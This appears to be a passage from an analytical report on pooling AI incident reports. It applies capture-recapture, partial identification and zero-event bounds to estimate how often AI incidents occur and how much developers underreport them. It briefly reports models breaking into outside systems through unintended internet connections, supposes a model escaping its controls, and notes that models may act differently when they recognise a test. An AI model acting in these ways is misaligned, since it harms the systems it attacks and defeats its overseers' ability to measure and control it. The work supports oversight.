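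An AI developer that reads every transcript is in the same position as Tesla, which is another reason for a pool to publish how much of their own activity developers monitor.

With medical devices, the main problem was public access. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA publishes most reports in a searchable database. But for about two decades it let some manufacturers instead send periodic summaries of well-known problems, which went into a database the public couldn't search. Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of this exemption in March 2019. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the hidden one.

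A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1 per cent of the reports. The FDA ended the programme that year and released about 5.7 million old reports. The public count was misleading without anyone having to lie, because the manufacturers were following the rules. State AI laws could have a similar effect, since they exclude some events from reporting and keep individual reports confidential. A pool should therefore publish every exemption and the number of events each one excludes.

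### Estimating what nobody reported

An analyst can use the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 25, and ten are on both. The first list therefore contains 40 per cent of the incidents on the second (10 ÷ 25). If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should contain about 40 per cent of those too, so its 40 incidents imply a total of 100. As a formula:

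estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number on both

The two lists contain 55 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 45 are on neither list. The estimate is rough, because the overlap of ten could easily have been seven or 13. A 95 per cent range for the total is about 60 to 130.

Both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition, and the analyst must match their entries correctly. If the analyst failed to match five of the ten shared incidents because their names or dates differed between the lists, the estimate would double to 200. The duplicate and merged entries in the OECD monitor would make such errors likely.

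The hardest condition to meet is that an incident's appearance on one list must not make it more likely to appear on the other. Two lists that draw on the news will both favour famous cases. Suppose there are really 200 incidents, of which 40 are famous and 160 obscure:

| | True number | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 24 | 15 | 9 | 40 |
| Obscure | 160 | 16 | 10 | 1 | 160 |
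| All together | 200 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 100 |

List A has 60 per cent of the famous incidents but only 10 per cent of the obscure ones, and list B favours famous incidents to a similar degree. Nine of the ten incidents that appear on both lists are famous. This overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are, so the combined estimate is only half the true total.

Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, but in practice an analyst would have to decide which incidents were famous. The estimate for obscure incidents also depends on a single match. With two matches it would fall to 80, and with none the formula would give no answer.

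The error is even larger when one list is copied from the other. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, for example, classifies reports from the AI Incident Database (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). If all 25 incidents on list B came from list A, the formula would give a total of 40, as if no incidents were missing. The estimate would be too high if companies told a regulator mainly about incidents that journalists hadn't found, because the regulator's list and a news-based list would rarely overlap.

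Anthropic's two searches could easily have missed the same incidents, because both looked for signs of internet access and relied on AI to review the results. The July search found three incidents, and the wider search found those three and one more. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3, or four, which suggests that Anthropic has found them all. If both searches missed some of the same incidents, that estimate is too low.

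A second list is more useful if it comes from a very different source, such as confidential reports from engineers or complaints from the organisations that models attacked. Suppose outsiders who had never seen a developer's reports found 20 of its incidents, and the developer had reported five of those 20. We would estimate that the developer reports about 25 per cent of its incidents, so if it had reported nine in total, there would have been about 36. The estimate would still leave out any incident that neither the developer nor the outsiders could have detected.

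## Which pooled conclusions can be trusted

An analyst who doesn't know how much contributors distort their reports, or how many incidents they miss, can still draw some conclusions from the pooled data. Economists use a method called partial identification to work out which ones. The analyst finds every true value consistent with the reports under a given assumption, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method, which he began to formalise in 1989.

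Suppose a pool received 20 incident reports last year. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions above it and adds one more.

| Added assumption | True number of incidents |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Each report describes a different, real incident | 20 or more |
| Contributors reported at least half of their incidents | 20 to 40 |
| They reported no more than 80 per cent | 25 to 40 |
| They reported exactly half | 40 |

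The last row gives the most precise answer, but few people would believe the assumption behind it. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. People who disagree about the last row may still agree on the second or third.

Without a minimum for the fraction of incidents that developers report, the reports can't put an upper limit on the total. Twenty reports would mean 200 incidents if developers report 10 per cent of them, and 2,000 if they report 1 per cent. An analyst would need a good reason to assume that AI developers report half. In September 2026, Parekh (2026) quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, a problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Many of those episodes may be trivial, so the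 reporting fraction can't be calculated from them, but they make it harder to assume that the fraction is high.

Some statisticians find such ranges too wide to be worth publishing. William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954 but later played them down for that reason. Manski answers that a wide range shows how little readers can conclude from the data without stronger assumptions. It also shows the people running a pool what to measure next.

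The seven kinds of claim below run roughly from the least demanding to the most.

### A failure can happen

One true report is enough to show that a failure is possible, no matter how much other contributors misreport. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Anyone who accepts this demonstration can conclude that such worms are possible, even without knowing how many models could run one.

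A claim based on a report fails if the report is false or describes something else. For example, some accounts listed Moonshot's downloaded test answers among the break-ins. Confidential reports need particular care because the body that collects them may not check them.

The easiest check is for an outsider to read the transcript. If the developer has kept the model and the test setup, the outsider can also repeat the test. A model that fails in 5 per cent of runs has about a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 60 runs. Sixty runs without a failure wouldn't refute the original report, though, because the model may fail in fewer than 5 per cent of runs.

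### It has happened at least so often

If the 20 reports describe 20 different, real incidents, at least 20 incidents happened. The analyst doesn't need to know what fraction of incidents were reported, because unreported incidents could only raise the total.

Duplicates and false alarms can make this claim false. The OECD monitor, for example, has three entries for one Meta incident. An analyst can catch these errors in a small pool of 20 reports by reading them all. If there are 2,000 reports, the analyst could check a random 100 against the rest of the pool. If 12 of those turned out to be duplicates or false alarms, the best estimate would be 1,760 real incidents, and a cautious minimum would be about 1,600.

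Pepper (2001), in *How Do Response Problems Affect Survey Measurement of Trends in Drug Use?*, applies the same reasoning to American teenagers. In one 1997 survey, 42 per cent of final-year school students said they had used illegal drugs in the past year. Pepper acknowledges that some teenagers brag, but he assumes that more students falsely deny drug use than falsely claim it, so he treats this figure as a minimum.

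### Why admissions carry more weight

An admission against interest is a statement that damages the person or company making it. People have less reason to make a false admission than a false denial. Pepper cites a 1988 comparison of arrestees' answers with urine tests, in which 27.9 per cent of all the arrestees falsely denied recent cocaine use and only 1.4 per cent falsely claimed it. About half of those who tested positive admitted using it. By these figures, roughly 95 per cent of the admissions were true, while about 40 per cent of the denials were false.

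Admissions of marijuana use were less reliable, with 6.4 per cent of arrestees falsely claiming to have used it. That may be because marijuana carried less stigma, or because urine tests are sometimes wrong too.

A similar calculation shows why an analyst learns more from an AI developer's admission than from its denial. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer's model escaped its controls last year. A developer whose model escaped would report it 30 per cent of the time, and a developer whose model didn't escape would mistakenly report an escape 0.1 per cent of the time. If the developer reports an escape, the chance that one happened rises to 99.7 per cent. If it reports none, the chance falls only to 41 per cent.

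Admissions also give lower bounds on rates. If developers only shade their results downward, each reported rate is a lower bound on that developer's true rate, and the highest reported rate is a lower bound on the highest true rate. In the invented pool where F and G understate their results, the highest report is E's 13 per cent, so at least one developer has a true rate of 13 per cent or more. When all seven developers subtract three points, the highest report is 10 per cent, which is a weaker but still valid lower bound. The average of the reports is also a lower bound on the true average.

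The invented pool leaves out chance, but in a real pool the highest of seven results is probably partly due to bad luck. Allowing for that, a highest report of 13 per cent from 400 runs would support a minimum of about 9 per cent. The minimum also applies only to the developer's own test setup. A developer that tests with safeguards off may report a higher rate than its customers would see.

Some apparent admissions serve the company's interests:

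- **Advertising:** a developer that sells security tools may gain by reporting that its model can break into networks.
- **Blaming someone else:** a report about a rival's model, or about a contractor's mistake, isn't an admission by the company that files it.
- **Admitting the lesser fault:** a company may disclose a minor incident to draw attention away from a serious one.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and a new framework for reporting them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The disclosure is good evidence that such incidents happened but weaker evidence that they were the worst, because OpenAI chose what to disclose and may gain from looking candid.

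### It has a particular cause

A company can admit an incident and still describe its cause in a flattering way. For example, "a contractor misconfigured the test" sounds better than "our model attacks real systems when it can", though both may be true of the same incident.

To establish a cause, the analyst has to assume that the report includes the relevant facts and that no other explanation fits them. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* warns that causes are especially hard to establish when nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the medical device. In NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard describes a similar problem with aircraft accidents, where investigators often have to reason backwards from incomplete facts and survivors may be afraid to admit a mistake. Reynard thinks incidents give better evidence than accidents because they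 are more frequent and the crew survive to describe them.

The think tank GovAI finds the same weakness in AI reporting. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that voluntary investigations of incidents such as the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. OpenAI notified EU authorities of that breach, but EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

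Accurate incident reports can still give a misleading count of causes if other incidents go unreported. Suppose a pool contains 20 accurate reports, 15 of them about incidents caused by a misconfigured test, and contributors failed to report another 20 incidents. Misconfigured tests could then have caused anywhere from 15 to 35 of the 40 incidents, or 38 to 88 per cent. A company may be more willing to report incidents it can blame on someone else, so an analyst can't assume the unreported ones have the same causes.

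The pool also leaves out the misconfigured tests where nothing went wrong. All six break-ins in Irregular's test environments involved an unintended internet connection, but a model can't break into an outside system without some kind of connection. The six cases don't show how often a model with a connection would misuse it.

AI developers can test a suspected cause more easily than accident investigators can, because they can replay the incident. An evaluator could run the same model 50 times with the suspected fault and 50 times without it. If the model misbehaved in 15 runs with the fault and one run without it, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The replay must match the original setup closely, and the model mustn't behave differently because it recognises a test.

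### It is becoming more common

The FDA says that reports of device problems can't on their own establish a rate, a change over time or a difference between devices. The same is true of AI incident reports.

Suppose reports double from 20 to 40 in a year. If the reporting fraction rose from 25 to 80 per cent over the same period, true incidents fell from 80 to 50. In general,

change in true incidents = change in reports ÷ change in reporting fraction

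where each change is the later figure divided by the earlier one. The analyst can conclude that incidents increased only if the reporting fraction less than doubled. It need not have stayed the same.

Misreporting can distort a trend if the amount of it changes over time. Pepper quotes a former US health secretary who said of drug surveys that "you get the same level of dissembling every year". He doubts this, because teenagers may hide drug use less when their friends disapprove of it less. In the survey he examined, reported use rose by 13 points between 1991 and 1997 while disapproval fell, so part of the rise may reflect more honest answers.

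He then calculated how much the true figure could have changed. He assumed that false denials were at least as common as false claims and became less common as disapproval fell.

| Largest share of students who might answer falsely | Possible change in true drug use, 1991–97 |
|---|---|
| 5% | Up by 8.0 to 14.6 points |
| 30% | Down by 17.0 points to up by 22.4 |

Drug use certainly rose if at most 5 per cent of answers were false, but it may have risen or fallen if up to 30 per cent were. A second national survey also showed an increase of nearly half, but this doesn't settle whether drug use rose, because the same change in attitudes could have affected the answers to both surveys.

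AI incidents may have a similar problem. After the disclosures of July 2026, other developers had less to fear from reporting a break-in, so the fraction of break-ins they reported probably rose along with the number of reports.

Developers that don't contribute can also change the trend. Suppose contributors account for 80 per cent of all runs, and their misbehaviour rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent. The industry's rate has also risen unless the other developers' rate fell by at least eight points (2 × 80 ÷ 20), which Pepper calls the "switching threshold". If nobody thinks the other developers' rate started as high as eight per cent, we can conclude that the industry's rate rose without having their figures, because their rate could not have fallen that far.

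The easiest check on an incident trend is to search both years' records again with the same method. Planting the same fake incidents in each year's records would show whether that method detects both years' incidents equally well. The analyst also needs the number of runs in each year.

### It occurs at a given rate

To estimate a rate, the analyst has to limit how far the estimate could be too high or too low. For incidents, this requires a range for the fraction of incidents that were reported and a range for the number of runs. If there were 20 to 40 incidents in exactly a million runs, the rate was between 20 and 40 per million. If the number of runs could have been anywhere from 800,000 to 1.25 million, the rate could have been between 16 and 50 per million.

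Published test results may leave out some runs. Suppose a developer ran a test 400 times but published only 300 runs, 24 of them harmful. The published rate would be 8 per cent.

1. With no assumption about the other 100 runs, between 24 and 124 of the 400 were harmful. The true rate is 6 to 31 per cent.
2. If the unpublished runs were at least as bad as the published ones, it is 8 to 31 per cent.
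3. If they were also no more than twice as bad, it is 8 to 10 per cent.
4. If the developer left out runs at random, the best estimate is 8 per cent.

The first range is 25 points wide because 25 per cent of the runs are missing. Running the test 40,000 times wouldn't narrow it if the developer still withheld a quarter of the results.

A developer can also publish every run but get some verdicts wrong. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, show that if at most a share *λ* of the data is wrong, the true proportion lies within *λ* of the reported one. In the invented pool, F reports that 3 per cent of its 400 runs were harmful, but it marked 36 harmful runs as harmless. If an analyst knew only that at most 10 per cent of F's verdicts were wrong, the range would be 0 to 13 per cent, which includes F's true rate of 12 per cent.

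The range would be much narrower if errors were equally likely to affect harmful and harmless runs. Horowitz and Manski call such data "contaminated", and call data "corrupted" when errors can depend on the truth. Shading depends on the truth, because a developer has a reason to relabel harmful runs but not harmless ones. Treating F's data as contaminated would give a range of 0 to 3.3 per cent, which excludes the true rate.

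Horowitz and Manski also criticise robust statistics for producing a single figure. These methods already assume a limit on how many reports are bad, so Horowitz and Manski would state that limit and publish the range it implies. Without a stated limit, readers cannot judge how far off a single figure could be.

Several testers can narrow the range if they measure the same thing. Suppose three bodies test one model with the same setup and, after allowing for missing runs and wrong verdicts, get ranges of 4 to 10, 2 to 7 and 6 to 15 per cent. The true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 6 and 7 per cent, with the lower limit coming from the widest range. If the three ranges didn't overlap, at least one of the assumptions behind them would be wrong.

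The easiest way to support a rate is usually to regrade a random sample of all the runs, which can also correct the reported average. If auditors choose the runs another way, their checks still help but narrow the range of possible rates less. In either case, the rate describes only one test setup, and showing that it applies to ordinary use would require data from there.

### One developer is safer than another

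A comparison of two developers combines the uncertainty about each. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives Horowitz and Manski's formula for the range of possible differences between two groups with missing or unusable data. The width of that range is the sum of the two groups' shares of missing or unusable data.

Suppose developer A publishes 90 per cent of its test runs, of which 12 per cent are harmful, and developer F publishes 80 per cent, of which 3 per cent are harmful. Depending on how many of the unpublished runs were harmful, A's true rate is between 10.8 and 20.8 per cent, and F's is between 2.4 and 22.4 per cent. A's rate could therefore be as much as 18.4 points higher than F's or 11.6 points lower. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case ranges for a difference often include zero, in which case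 the data can't show which group did better.

The analyst can also calculate how much missing data it would take to overturn the comparison. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) develops this approach for more complicated problems. Suppose A and F each ran 400 tests and withheld 33. Of the 367 runs each published, 44 of A's and 11 of F's were harmful, a gap of nine percentage points. If all of F's withheld runs were harmful and none of A's were, each developer had 44 harmful runs in total. A's rate is therefore still higher than F's if each withheld fewer than 33 runs, or about 8 per cent of its tests. Far fewer withheld runs could overturn a gap of two points.

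Differences in test setup add to the uncertainty. If each developer's setup could have shifted its result by four points in either direction, setup differences could account for eight points of the nine-point gap, even if no runs were missing. Incident counts are even less suitable for comparing developers, because the developer that searches hardest for incidents may find the most and look the least safe.

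The easiest check is for one outsider to run the same test on both models. About 135 runs of each model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 12 and 3 per cent, but the same chance of telling 12 from 10 per cent would take about 3,800 runs of each. A detected difference would show only that one model did better on that test, not that its developer is safer in general, because rankings can change from one safety test to another.

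### It does not happen

A lack of reports in the pool gives companies and regulators only weak evidence that a serious failure doesn't happen. Anthropic's break-ins, for example, came to light months after they occurred.

A large number of clean test runs is better evidence, but it can only limit the failure rate. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is

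(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If an event occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate after *n* trials without an event is therefore about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who claimed no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. The paper credits the formula to the statistician James Hanley and applies it when *n* is above 30.

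If one developer has no failures in 400 runs, the upper limit on its model's failure rate is 0.75 per cent. If all seven developers have no failures in 400 runs each, the pool has 2,800 clean runs and the limit falls to about 0.11 per cent, or one in 930. That limit applies to the average of the seven models, and any one of them could have a higher rate. A rate of 0.11 per cent would mean about 1,100 failures a day in a service that handled a million runs daily.

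The limit depends on several conditions:

- **Every run is in the pool.** If the developers withheld only 28 of their 2,800 runs and all 28 were harmful, the rate would be 1 per cent, about nine times the limit.
- **The grader notices failures.** If it catches half of them, the limit doubles.
- **The runs are independent.** Repeating one question 400 times tells the analyst little about other questions.
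- **The test setup matches the claim.** Clean runs with a safety filter on don't show what the model would do without it.

Some statisticians think 3/*n* is too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the clean runs with what else they know, because a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits, and that comparisons can become incoherent. For example, a model with no failures in 30 runs would get a limit of 10 per cent, and would look worse than a model with two failures in 100 runs if the analyst used the observed rate of 2 per cent for that model.

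These are good reasons not to use 3/*n* as a best estimate. But in a safety pool, much of the other information may come from the developers, so using it would let their interests influence the estimate again. The easiest check is to compare the number of runs submitted with the developer's computing records, then plant known failures among the transcripts to see whether the grader finds them.

| Claim | Assumption needed | What breaks it | Cheapest check |
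|---|---|---|---|
| It can happen | One report is true | A false or misread report | Read the transcript and repeat the test |
| It happened at least so often | The reports describe different, real incidents | Duplicates and false alarms | Check all the reports or a random sample |
| It has a particular cause | The report gives the relevant facts, and other explanations don't fit | Self-serving or incomplete accounts | Replay the incident with and without the suspected cause |
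| It is becoming more common | The reporting fraction rose by a smaller factor than the reports did | More searching, or less embarrassment about reporting | Search both periods' records in the same way |
| It occurs at a given rate | Known limits on missing data and errors, and a known number of runs | Withheld runs, wrong verdicts or an unusual test setup | Regrade a random sample of all runs |
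| One developer is safer | Missing data and differences in setup are too small to close the gap | Unequal disclosure, searching or test conditions | Have one outsider run the same test on both models |
| It does not happen | For a rate below 3/*n*: every run reported, every failure detected, and independent runs in the relevant setup | One real failure, or a few withheld runs | Check the run count and plant known failures |
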